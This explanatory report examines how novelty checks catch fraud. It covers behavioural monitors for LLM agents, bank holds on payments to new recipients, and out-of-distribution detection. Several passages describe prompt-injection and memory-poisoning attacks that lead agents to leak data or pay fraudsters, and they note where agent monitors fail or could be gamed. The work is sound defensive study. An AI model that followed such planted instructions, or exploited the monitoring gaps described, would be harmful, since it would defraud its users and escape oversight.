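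The most serious difference is that prompt injection doesn't change any of the features a login check examines. A thief with a stolen password logs in from their own machine, so the address and browser are informative. An agent under prompt injection still uses its usual machine, account and keys, so any sign of the attack has to be in what the agent does.

The check's accuracy then depends heavily on which details of the action it records. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector for agents that leak data after an attacker has planted instructions in their stored memory. The detector had access to the order of operations but not the recipients. It flagged about 41% of harmless sessions across 13 models because they involved the same operations as an attack. An agent that looks up a deadline and emails its own team differs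 only in the recipient's address from one that looks up a secret and emails an attacker.

### Baselines measured on agents

Microsoft already sells a version of this check for agents. According to Microsoft, its Entra ID Protection service, which monitors an organisation's accounts, grades a person's unfamiliar sign-in as low, medium or high risk by how unfamiliar it is. Microsoft says a related check for improbable travel starts only after a new user has 14 days or 10 logins of history, whichever comes first.

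For agents, the service flags "unfamiliar resource access" when an agent targets resources it doesn't usually access. According to Microsoft's documentation as of May 2026, all the agent detections run offline and can take up to 48 hours to appear in reports. An administrator can have the service block a flagged agent, but only after the agent's first contact with the unfamiliar resource.

Published tests of behavioural baselines for agents are recent and mostly discouraging. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) built sessions of about 51 tool calls from recorded runs of an older model. Twelve simulated users each had their own mix of email, calendar and file tasks. The baseline summarised which tools each user's agent normally called, how varied the inputs were and the timing of the calls. Shavit then inserted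 hijacked calls into otherwise normal sessions. At a 5% false positive rate, the behavioural detectors caught between 7% and 12% of the hijacks, little better than picking sessions at random.

A check based on the user's task did far better. Before the agent read any outside content, a language model used the user's request to list the tools the job should need, along with any limits on their inputs and order. Ordinary code then compared each call with that plan, which caught 76% of the hijacks. In its full form, the check also flagged 40% of harmless tasks, and a relaxed version that let the agent look up the user's own data freely still flagged 28%.

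Shavit's baseline recorded no hosts or recipients, so the result is weak evidence about detecting first contact with either. It does show that an agent's general habits are a poor indicator of whether it has been hijacked, because one or two bad calls among fifty barely change the average and the agent's normal work varies enough to hide them.

Tools absent from a detector's training data cause a separate problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on records of tool calls and then tested them with a growing share of unfamiliar tools. Once about half the calls used unfamiliar tools, the better detectors lost their lead, and beyond that point the ranking reversed. One detector represented every unfamiliar tool with a single "unknown" marker, but the marker had never appeared in training, so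 its meaning was arbitrary. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed this. Like smoothing, this prepares a model for values missing from its training data.

Good scores in tests of this kind can also mislead. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.94 for TraceAegis, an agent detector. According to Abbasi and colleagues, about half of TraceAegis's test cases were attacks, a far higher share than a deployer should expect.

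Novelty seems to work better when combined with other signals. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's systems and built baselines of normal behavior for each person, device and service. The baselines flagged pairs that had never occurred together, such as a service calling a method for the first time. Detectors that raised an alert on any single signal found many attacks only when they also raised hundreds or thousands of false alarms a day. A detector that added up the signals for each identity, giving less weight to those that fired often, found 49% of attacks with no more than ten false alarms a day. These are best-case figures because the simulated company logged everything perfectly. Ordinary software services also repeat themselves much more than agents do.

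### A language model as the judge of novelty

Some requests have no history for a log-based score to use. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella of Cisco, 2025) proposes that a language model judge such requests instead. The design is for agents that come up with tasks nobody wrote a rule for.

The agent submits its goal. The judge works out the smallest set of permissions the task needs and gives the task a risk score, which in the simplest version is the score of the riskiest tool involved. It also estimates its own uncertainty, from 0 to 1, based on how complex and novel the request is. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, the request goes to a human security officer. Otherwise the system issues a temporary pass that covers only those permissions.

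In the first of two worked cases, an agent wants to isolate a compromised database, copy its traffic for analysis and restore a replacement from backup. Changing the firewall has a risk of 9.5 out of 10, above the threshold of 8, and the judge's uncertainty is 0.75, above the threshold of 0.6, so the request goes to a person. In the second case, an agent wants to count the day's sales leads and post the total in a chat channel. The risk is 3 and the uncertainty is 0.1, both below the thresholds, so the agent gets its pass automatically.

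Fleming and colleagues report no measurements, and neither case shows that judging novelty adds anything. The firewall request would have gone to a person because of its risk alone, and the sales request was low in both risk and novelty. A more useful test would be a harmless-looking request that is new to the organisation, such as sending the same sales total to an outside analytics service for the first time.

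The judge might well miss the first time an agent posts a daily sales count, because the task looks routine. In the published design, the judge receives the goal, a set of security principles and a list of tools with their risks, but no log of what the agent has done before. It can therefore recognise requests that are unusual in general, based on its training data, but not requests that are unusual for this agent. A deployer could add the agent's history to the judge's instructions, or include a score like Freeman and colleagues' as another input.

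The uncertainty estimate is a weak point too, because a model can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar task. Fleming and colleagues suggest running the judge several times, or using several different judges, and measuring how much the proposed permissions differ. They leave open how to make this estimate match the judge's actual error rate, and how to stop an agent from wording its request to lower the estimate.

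To save time, they also suggest storing the result for tasks the system has approved automatically, so that an identical request can skip the judge later. The system would then recognize only exact matches as familiar, so a reworded request would count as new. It would also approve an identical request even if the chat channel had since been opened to outsiders.

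## Checks and delays on payments to new recipients

Prompt injection leaves an agent's login looking normal, and banks face a similar problem with authorised push payment (APP) scams. In these scams, a fraudster tricks an account holder into sending money. The account holder makes the payment from their usual phone, so the recipient may be the only unfamiliar part. Banks try to intervene before the money leaves because it is hard to get back. After October 2024, UK firms that had sent such payments recovered only 16% of the value their customers could reclaim, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

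### What each check adds

A bank can respond in several ways to a new recipient or a new device:

| Response | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Match the recipient's name | Information about who holds the account | A fraudster whose real account name the payer expects to see |
| Show a warning | Information about common scams | A payer who trusts the fraudster more than the bank |
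| Ask for a second factor, such as a code from a card reader | Evidence that the account holder is making the payment | An account holder who has been deceived |
| Lower the limit | Some time, because a large sum takes several payments | A series of smaller payments |
| Hold the payment | Time for the payer to reconsider and the bank to investigate | A payer who still believes the story afterwards |

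The UK's name-matching service, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name the payer typed with the name on the receiving account. It began in 2019 with the largest providers and now covers around 99% of Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant bank transfers. It works best against redirection, where a fraudster sends an invoice in a real builder's name but with a different account number. The payer can't detect this from the invoice alone, because the receiving bank holds the record of whose account it is. Name matching does little against a romance scam in which the victim already knows the name on the account.

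A second factor, such as a card reader, helps against a thief who has only the password, but not when a scammer has deceived the customer into making the payment. The extra step can also put customers off legitimate payments. One stakeholder told Frontier Economics that the share of customers completing a payment fell by around 10 percentage points after a provider introduced card-reader checks for first payments to a merchant through Open Banking. Open Banking lets other companies' apps start bank payments. Figures for checks triggered by newness alone are rare, but this one doesn't show how many of the lost payments were scams.

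### Rules based on novelty and rules based on amount

Since 16 December 2024, banks in Singapore have had to impose a 12-hour cooling-off period when a customer activates a digital security token, which approves transactions, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. An equivalent duty covers logins to payment accounts on a new device. During the cooling-off period, DBS customers can't add payees, raise limits, turn off notifications or change their contact details, according to the bank's *About Shared Responsibility Framework (SRF)*.

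The rule combines two kinds of novelty, since it stops a new device from adding a new recipient. A thief with stolen login details has to wait 12 hours, while the bank alerts the real customer immediately. Mondaq's *Combatting payment account fraud* explains that the framework does not cover payments victims intended to make, such as those in love scams.

Singapore's 24-hour hold depends on the amount withdrawn rather than on whether the recipient is new. Seven major retail banks introduced it on 15 October 2025 for personal accounts holding at least S$50,000. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), the hold applies when a payment and the previous 24 hours' withdrawals together exceed half the balance. The bank then holds or rejects that payment and all later ones. Regular standing payments and bills to recognised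 organisations are exempt.

This rule makes no exception for recipients the customer has paid for years. Customers can't approve recipients in advance, and even a transfer to their own account at another bank may be held, because the sending bank can't see who owns it. ABS's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025) says the threshold is S$50,000 because a lower one could cause too many false alerts.

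Since 30 October 2024, UK law has given payment firms more time to hold suspicious payments. According to the Reserve Bank of India's *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), they can hold a payment for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that fraud or dishonesty led to it. The bank has to tell the payer why, and can use the time to contact the recipient's bank or the police. A new recipient alone would presumably not be sufficient grounds.

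In May 2024 the Swedish banks' association announced a package of measures that included cooling-off periods and extra confirmation steps for new payees, but it left the details to each bank.

In April 2026, India's central bank proposed holding transfers of ₹10,000 or more for one hour, during which the payer could cancel. Transfers above that amount made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. The amount triggered the delay, but payers could exempt recipients they trusted, so in practice it would have applied mostly to payments to recipients not on an approved list.

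The central bank has since dropped the mandatory one-hour delay, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). Its November draft would instead require banks to let customers have payments checked by someone they trust, set their own limits, and stop payments with a switch. MK reports in *RBI draft* that these rules would apply from July 2027.

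### Why a delay can work where a question fails

A deceived payer will usually answer a bank's question in good faith but incorrectly. Someone in a romance scam says yes when the bank asks, "Do you know this person?" The answer rests on the same false belief that led to the payment, so the bank learns very little by repeating the question.

The Reserve Bank of India argues that fraudsters rely on urgency and constant pressure, and that a delay can break their hold on the payer. During the delay, the payer may also talk to a relative, or the bank may receive a complaint about the same account. In NTU's *To fight scams, banks and the authorities now have more control* (2025), Raymond See of DBS's anti-scam team describes customers who insist on a transfer and lash out at staff. He says "quite a number" of customers, including some who argue, later call to cancel within the 24-hour delay. This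 is one employee's impression, without a count, but it is consistent with the Reserve Bank's argument.

A delay protects payers much less if they can turn it off. The Indian proposal would have let payers exempt a particular transfer or recipient, and the central bank acknowledged that fraudsters might talk victims into doing so. Singapore avoids this problem because it does not allow recipients to be approved in advance, though a customer with an urgent payment can still verify it with the bank during the hold.

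Some victims keep believing the fraudster for months. UK firms told Frontier Economics that a conversation with trained staff is often the best way to change a victim's mind, but that this can take several calls, some lasting hours, and may still fail. India's trusted-person proposal would instead put the question to someone less likely to be under the fraudster's influence.

### What the UK evaluation can and cannot separate

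The fullest recent evidence on preventing these scams comes from an evaluation by Frontier Economics, a consultancy, for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. The evaluation was mainly about a rule, in force since 7 October 2024, that requires payment firms to reimburse eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so both have a reason to stop scams.

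Frontier Economics found that after the rule took effect, the monthly value of scams sent through Faster Payments was about 21% below its 2023 level, a fall of £73 million a year. The number of scam payments fell from about 39,600 a month to 34,700. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported a 19% rise in APP fraud in 2025. Both figures can be right, because UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the payment happened.

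The 21% can't be attributed to checks on new recipients. The reimbursement rule affected every firm at once, which left no comparison group, and Frontier Economics could not control for other influences. The law allowing longer holds came into force only 23 days after the rule, and name matching had been expanding since 2023, but the evaluation covered neither.

Eight firms reported introducing holds on high-risk payments, but firms were also adding fraud models, warnings and staff at the same time. One company with a new hold-and-release system said its losses were about half what it had forecast, but it had made all these other changes too. Firms did not supply comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were legitimate, so nobody can calculate the holds' false positive rate from this evaluation.

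There is better evidence that liability gave firms a reason to act. Among the five firms with the highest rates of outgoing fraud before the rule, fraud relative to payments fell by 43% to 88%. Among the five with the lowest rates, the change ranged from a 36% fall to a 64% rise. Some of that difference could be unusually high and low rates moving back towards the average, but firms new to mandatory reimbursement described it as a reason to invest. Reimbursement probably led banks to use more checks, which makes the effects of reimbursement and checks even harder to separate.

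The Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) said that the major banks' security measures together prevented S$78 million in losses in the first seven months of 2025. This figure also doesn't isolate the effect of any one measure, and it predates the 24-hour hold on accounts that are being emptied.

### The payments after the first

A check on new recipients covers only the first payment to each recipient, but many scams involve several payments. The UK average is 1.7 payments per scam. If every victim sent all their payments to one account, about 41% of scam payments would come after the first. Romance-scam victims make about ten payments on average, so a check that ran only on the first would not cover the other nine.

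The first payment is also often the smallest. Kenneth Lee, a 29-year-old in Singapore whose case appears in NTU's article, began by sending S$500 or S$1,000 at a time to a supposed investment scheme, and its app showed him small "profits". He then sent S$5,000, S$10,000 and finally S$20,000 at a time, and lost close to S$165,000 over two months. A check on new recipients would have run when he had no more than S$1,000 at stake and had not yet seen any fake profits that might have made him suspicious or confident.

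Singapore's later rule about emptied accounts might not have helped either. It covers balances of at least S$50,000, so a customer has to move more than S$25,000 within 24 hours to trigger it. If Lee kept his savings in one account and never sent more than S$20,000 in a day, he could have lost them all without triggering the rule, although other fraud checks might have stopped the transfers.

A running total for each recent recipient would cover this gap. A bank could check the first payment, then check again when the total sent to that recipient passed S$5,000 and S$20,000. Frontier Economics found some evidence that fraudsters now ask victims for several smaller payments, but these would still trigger the later checks once their total passed those thresholds. Fraudsters could avoid the later checks by using several receiving accounts, but each new account would trigger a first-payment check.

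### What an agent should verify about a new supplier

A person may calm down if a payment is delayed overnight, but an agent that reads the same forged invoice the next morning will probably reach the same conclusion. Delaying an agent's payment helps only if a person or another system uses the time to obtain new evidence.

Suppose the invoice agent receives a first bill from a supplier called Northfield Paper. A useful check would establish that:

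1. The company ordered the paper and received it, according to its own purchasing records.
2. Someone with authority accepted Northfield as a supplier.
3. The name on the receiving account matches Northfield's, according to the bank.
4. Northfield confirms the account number when an employee calls.

The fourth step has to use a phone number from the signed contract or another source that the invoice could not have influenced. If the employee calls the number printed on a forged invoice, the fraudster will answer and confirm the payment details. Asking the agent to find the number is also risky, because text planted in the invoice could direct it to a fake website. A separate program could look up the number without seeing the invoice, much as Chrome keeps untrusted web content away from the model that checks whether a site is relevant.

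One UK bank gave customers an independent way to check phone calls from people claiming to be the bank. Its app began showing whether the bank was really on the line. The bank told Frontier Economics that this and new detection rules had contributed to a fall of more than 70% in reports of scams in which callers impersonate the bank.

The agent's record of familiar recipients should include account numbers as well as names. Otherwise a fraudster could pose as a supplier of ten years, announce a change of bank, and receive the next payment unchecked. If the account number changes, the payment should go through the third and fourth steps again, even though the supplier is familiar.

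The contact details used to check payments also need protection. India's April proposal would have made customers wait 24 hours to change their trusted person, and Singapore blocks changes to contact details during the cooling-off period. The invoice agent should not be able to edit supplier phone numbers or the list of people who approve payments. If it could, a planted instruction could lead it to replace the reviewer before requesting the payment.

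A company can't assume its bank will check or delay payments to new recipients. Singapore's 24-hour safeguard covers personal accounts, and the UK's mandatory reimbursement covers individuals, small charities and businesses with fewer than ten employees. Larger companies would have to run their own checks and might bear the whole loss.

Checks and delays seem manageable for invoices, which often allow weeks for payment, so an overnight hold rarely makes a payment late. In the earlier invented example, the agent made 400 first payments a year, seven of them harmful. At ten minutes per phone call, checking all 400 would take about 67 hours, or nearly ten hours for each harmful payment caught. A company could reduce that time by skipping the call for small bills, as long as it kept a running total for each supplier.

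### New merchants in agent payment protocols

Payment systems designed for agents focus on proving that the user authorised a purchase. In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025, the proof is a digitally signed record called a mandate. When the user is present, they sign the final cart, including the merchant, items and price, so the approval step is the same for new and familiar merchants.

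When the user is away, the agent works from a mandate the user signed earlier, which describes what to buy and on what conditions. In the original specification, the mandate can optionally list permitted merchants. Without a list, the agent may buy from any suitable merchant, including an unknown shop, without asking the user. The user can require the agent to ask for confirmation of the cart, but this requirement also applies to familiar shops.

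Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both announced in 2025, mostly help merchants and payment firms recognise legitimate agents. To protect customers from untrustworthy merchants, card payments still depend largely on older safeguards. Banks and payment firms vet merchants before they can accept cards, and customers can dispute a charge and have it reversed. The Reserve Bank of India points out that transfers between bank accounts have no comparable safeguard.

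The payment method should therefore affect how strictly an agent treats a new recipient. A shopping agent that pays an unfamiliar shop by card can often recover the money if the goods never arrive. The invoice agent, which pays Northfield by bank transfer, is much less likely to recover its payment. A mandate would show that someone approved the payment, but not whether the account belonged to a fraudster.

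## Detecting inputs unlike a model's training data

Login and payment checks compare an action with a log of earlier ones. The log can show that the invoice agent has never paid Northfield Paper, but not whether the agent's model was trained on anything resembling Northfield's invoice. The model's confidence may not show this either. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it chose was 91%.

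*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits an earlier paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". A detector needs a score for how familiar an input looks and a threshold below which it flags the input. To test a detector, researchers usually train a classifier on one collection of images, then mix new images from that collection with images from another. They often set the threshold so that 95% of the familiar images pass, and count how many unfamiliar ones also pass. They also report the AUC, a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5.

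### Three scores

Suppose the invoice agent uses a small classifier to sort documents into invoices, receipts and contracts. For each document, the network computes one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits z into probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score is the highest of these:

highest probability = exp(largest z) ÷ [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the bottom half of that fraction alone. In its simplest form, the energy score is

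energy = −ln[exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)]

A higher energy means a less familiar input. Four invented documents show how the two scores can disagree:

| Document | Logits (invoice, receipt, contract) | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary invoice | 10, 2, 1 | 99.95% | −10.0 |
| Invoice stamped "paid" | 8, 8, 1 | 50% | −8.7 |
| Restaurant menu | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | −2.4 |
| Court summons | 5, −3, −4 | 99.95% | −5.0 |

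A rule that flags any document below 90% probability catches the menu but misses the summons. It also flags the stamped invoice, a familiar kind of document that fits two classes. A rule that flags any document with an energy above −7 handles all four documents correctly.

The summons gets the same probability as the ordinary invoice because each of its logits is exactly 5 lower, and probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Energy also depends on how high the logits are overall. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a familiar photo and an unfamiliar photo of a house number had top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Across six collections of unfamiliar images, using energy instead of top probability cut the share wrongly accepted as familiar from 51% to 33%.

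The third score uses the network's internal representation, the list of numbers f(x) it computes just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far this list lies from the average μ for each class c, using the Mahalanobis distance:

score = the largest value, over all classes c, of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

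Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary, and dividing by it gives more weight to deviations in numbers that normally vary little. Suppose the representation has only two numbers, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the average invoice is at (0, 0). A document at (3, 0) has a squared distance of 9 ÷ 4, or 2.25. A document at (0, 2) is closer in a straight line, but its squared distance is 4 ÷ 0.25, or 16.

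Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of things like dogs and trucks, and tested it on photos of house numbers. With the threshold set to pass 95% of CIFAR-10 photos, the network's highest class probability flagged 32% of the house numbers and the basic Mahalanobis score flagged 55%. The Mahalanobis score's detection rate rose to 96% when they combined distances from several layers of the network and slightly adjusted each image before scoring.

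All three scores are now baselines, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes them among the roughly twenty it compares. None has become the standard choice, and the early gains have not carried over reliably to harder tests. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested logit-based scores, including the highest probability and energy, on 14 image classifiers. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed as familiar. Methods that combined distances with logits did not consistently beat methods that used only one of them. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that the performance of several existing methods depends heavily on which dataset supplies the unfamiliar images, and its own method does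 not perform best on every dataset.

### Unfamiliar images that a model rates as likely

A more direct approach is to train a generative model, which learns how probable each possible input is, and flag improbable inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail because the model can rate unfamiliar kinds of input as more probable than familiar ones. They measured probability in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more probable image. A model trained on CIFAR-10 photos averaged 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 photos and 2.39 on images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise rated handwritten digits as more probable than clothing. Two other types of generative model gave similar results.

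Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to variance. House-number photos vary less than CIFAR-10 photos and lie in a region where a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns high probability, even though its training set contains nothing like them. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photos a higher probability than house-number photos. A model trained on detailed invoices could similarly give a high probability to a bare one-line invoice, because so little in it is hard to predict.

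Li and colleagues show that even a perfect generative model of familiar inputs can be poor at detecting unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve centred on 2. A perfect model of the familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although an input at 2 is far more likely to be unfamiliar than one at −2. To treat them differently, a detector needs some information about where unfamiliar inputs lie.

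### Near and far

Researchers call an unfamiliar input "far" if it differs from the training data in both content and style, as house numbers differ from photos of dogs, and "near" if its content is similar. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) found that the Mahalanobis score works very well on far inputs but often fails on near ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because telling the three training classes apart had not required the features that distinguish a dog from a cat.

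The gap appears in text too. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a program on newspaper text to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. The highest probability it gave any label for a word separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUC of 0.80. For blogs, which are written more like newspapers, the AUC was 0.61.

Most of the important new inputs the invoice agent encounters will probably closely resemble familiar ones. A second bank's portal looks much like the first bank's, except that its date field puts the month first. A forged invoice is even closer to what the agent has seen, because the forger has copied a real one.

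### What no detector can learn

Better scores can't remove all of these limits. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if a training procedure that sees only familiar examples can approach the lowest achievable error, as its training data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs it might face. They prove that without restrictions on those combinations, detection is not learnable by any non-trivial family of detectors.

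In a simplified case, two companies train models on the same genuine invoices. At the first company, the unfamiliar inputs are restaurant menus, so the best detector passes everything that looks like an invoice. At the second, they are forged invoices, some identical to genuine ones. If those exact forgeries are common enough, the best detector flags every copy, genuine or forged. A procedure that uses only the training data produces the same detector for both companies, so it can't produce the best one for each.

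Fang and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions on the family of detectors, detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reached the same negative result without those conditions. Unfamiliar inputs could still lie in the gaps between the examples a procedure has seen, however many it has seen.

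If unfamiliar inputs are always at least some known distance from familiar ones, a detector can accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest, and its error rate falls as examples accumulate. This may be why detection often works on standard test sets, where the unfamiliar images tend to be clearly different. A forger, by contrast, tries to make a fake invoice indistinguishable from a real one. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their negative results to the AUC and concluded that no single algorithm should be expected to work everywhere.

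### The wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that the usual scores measure the wrong things. Distance scores measure whether an input produces unusual features, while probability and energy scores measure whether the network is unsure which known class applies. Neither measures whether the input came from a different source. For example, some photos in ImageNet, a large collection used to train image classifiers, show several objects, so the network is rightly unsure how to label them. Scores based on its uncertainty could hardly separate these familiar photos from unfamiliar ones, with an AUC of about 0.6.

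Adding an "anything else" class works only for unfamiliar inputs similar to the examples used to train that class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network recognised that bottles and cans were neither keyboards nor porcupines, but it failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

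A second objection is that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably identify a model's errors, because a model can handle unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. Li and colleagues point out that a hospital would usually prefer a model that copes with images from another hospital's machines to one that only flags them. Training a model to detect unfamiliar inputs can also conflict with making it cope with them. Training a network to be unsure about outside images made it better at detecting most kinds of unfamiliar input, but cut its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

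One of their language tests shows how the two objections differ. They trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then scored sentence pairs from two other collections. In each collection, more than 90% of the pairs passed as familiar. One collection, SNLI, has the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model may have handled many of its pairs correctly, and flagging them would have achieved little. In the other, QNLI, the task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Missing these pairs is more worrying because the model's three answers don't fit that task.

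A defender of these scores can reply that Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting mistakes and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate problems from the start. Their score helped with both, separating correct from incorrect answers on CIFAR-10 with an AUC of 0.93, and film reviews from product reviews with an AUC of 0.95. If the aim is to catch mistakes, it makes sense to measure the network's uncertainty, and letting through an unfamiliar input that the model handles well does no harm.

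That reply works for questions of competence, except when the model is confidently wrong. It is much weaker when the concern is fraud or missing authorisation, because a model can read every document correctly and still miss either one.

### Conformal p-values

Whatever the score, someone has to choose the threshold, and a raw score gives no indication of how many false alarms to expect. Conformal anomaly detection, which Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, explain with worked code, turns any score into a number with a statistical meaning. The deployer sets aside n normal cases that played no part in building the score, known as the calibration set. With higher scores meaning less familiar, each new case gets

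p = (1 + number of calibration cases that score at least as high) ÷ (n + 1)

Suppose the invoice agent's deployer has 99 calibration invoices, and three of them score at least as high as a new one. Then p is 4 ÷ 100, or 0.04, and a rule that flags every p of 0.05 or less would flag the new invoice. If the new invoice was drawn the same way as the other 99, it is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all 100. Its chance of ranking in the top five and causing a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

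The bound holds for any score, even random numbers, which would catch only about 5% of unusual invoices. The size of the calibration set limits how low p can go. With 99 cases the minimum is 0.01, so a deployer who wants at most one false alarm per thousand normal invoices needs at least 999 cases.

The bound is also an average over all the calibration sets the deployer could draw. Bates, Candès and colleagues warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) that a deployer with an unlucky set may get too many false alarms on every later batch. They offer a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but it sometimes misses more outliers.

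At a 5% false-alarm rate, the agent in the earlier example, which made 9,600 payments a year to known suppliers, would raise about 480 false alarms a year. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of flags that are false. It sorts m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its position times α ÷ m, where α is the allowed share of false flags, and flags everything up to that point. But the procedure requires the whole batch of p-values at once, and an agent needs a result before each action. Some versions decide one case at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative.

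The guarantee limits false alarms only among cases drawn from the same distribution as the calibration cases, so it doesn't cover every harmless action that might be flagged. If the calibration cases are all invoices from existing suppliers, the check could flag every honest new supplier and still meet the guarantee.

### Why an agent's actions break the condition

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new one are equally probable in any order. An agent's actions are not exchangeable, because each depends on the results of earlier ones. Once the invoice agent opens the second bank's portal, its next thirty clicks will be there too. If one looks unusual, most of them probably will, so false alarms come in clusters. The check can also change the agent's behavior. After a block, the agent looks for another route, and a calibration log collected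 without blocks contains no examples of this.

Statisticians have weakened the condition in several ways. According to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), earlier work proved that the method still works for many kinds of dependent data, but with a looser bound. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) adjusts the thresholds for data that change over time. Another approach gives more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble current conditions, but Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that no weighting can correct for values that never occur in the calibration set. A first contact is such a value, unless the score uses a broader category that does occur there, such as "bank portal".

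A deployer could also calibrate on whole sessions, using the highest score from each normal session as one calibration case and comparing every new action's score with those maximums. At a 5% setting, at most one normal session in twenty would then trigger any alarm, however strongly its actions depend on each other. The sessions would still have to be exchangeable, and they would not be if the agent carried memories between them or the user started a new project.

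*Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns that interleaving several data streams can mask their dependence on time, so a diagnostic test may suggest that the data are exchangeable when they are not. For example, a log that mixes the actions of fifty agents might pass such a test even though each agent's actions come in runs of similar actions.

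Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a running total, called a conformal martingale, for detecting that conditions have changed. In one version, the total starts at 1 and each new p-value multiplies it by 0.5 ÷ √p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three in a row bring it to 125, while a p-value of 1 halves it. If the data remain exchangeable and the p-values are computed suitably, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. This method suits an agent whose work has gradually shifted, but it is too slow to catch a first payment to a fraudster, because a single odd action usually moves the total too little to signal a change. It can also miss a large shift, because the data can change drastically while the p-values still look normal, as *Conformal Blindness* (2026) shows.

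### Large language models

Most of these methods assume a classifier with a fixed list of classes and a known training set, and a large language model has neither. It assigns probabilities to the next word or part of a word, and these may be spread out even on a familiar task, simply because several wordings would do. For example, an agent confirming a routine payment could write either "Payment sent" or "Paid".

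The Mahalanobis score requires averages over the training data, which only the developer has for most commercial models. A deployer could compute the averages from its own documents instead, but the score would measure how far an input is from those documents, not from the training data. That may be more useful for oversight, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned to handle the case. Signs inside the model that an input is familiar might show this, if the deployer can read them.

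Almost any document resembles something in the training data of a model trained on much of the public internet, so few inputs are far from all of that data, and the hard near cases remain. Larger models separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs better, but the improvement with size is slow. Li and colleagues tested a simple classifier that used the internal features of an image model pretrained on internet-scale data. They gave the classifier labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have, and its AUC on the harder images was still more than five points below perfect.

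A language model is a generative model, so a deployer with access to its probabilities could flag text to which the model assigns low probability. The warning from Nalisnick and colleagues seems relevant here, though they studied images. A forged invoice that copies a common template consists mostly of predictable text. The account number is the part that matters, but it is hard to predict in genuine invoices too, so a low probability there would not distinguish the forgery.

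### Detectors for agent trajectories

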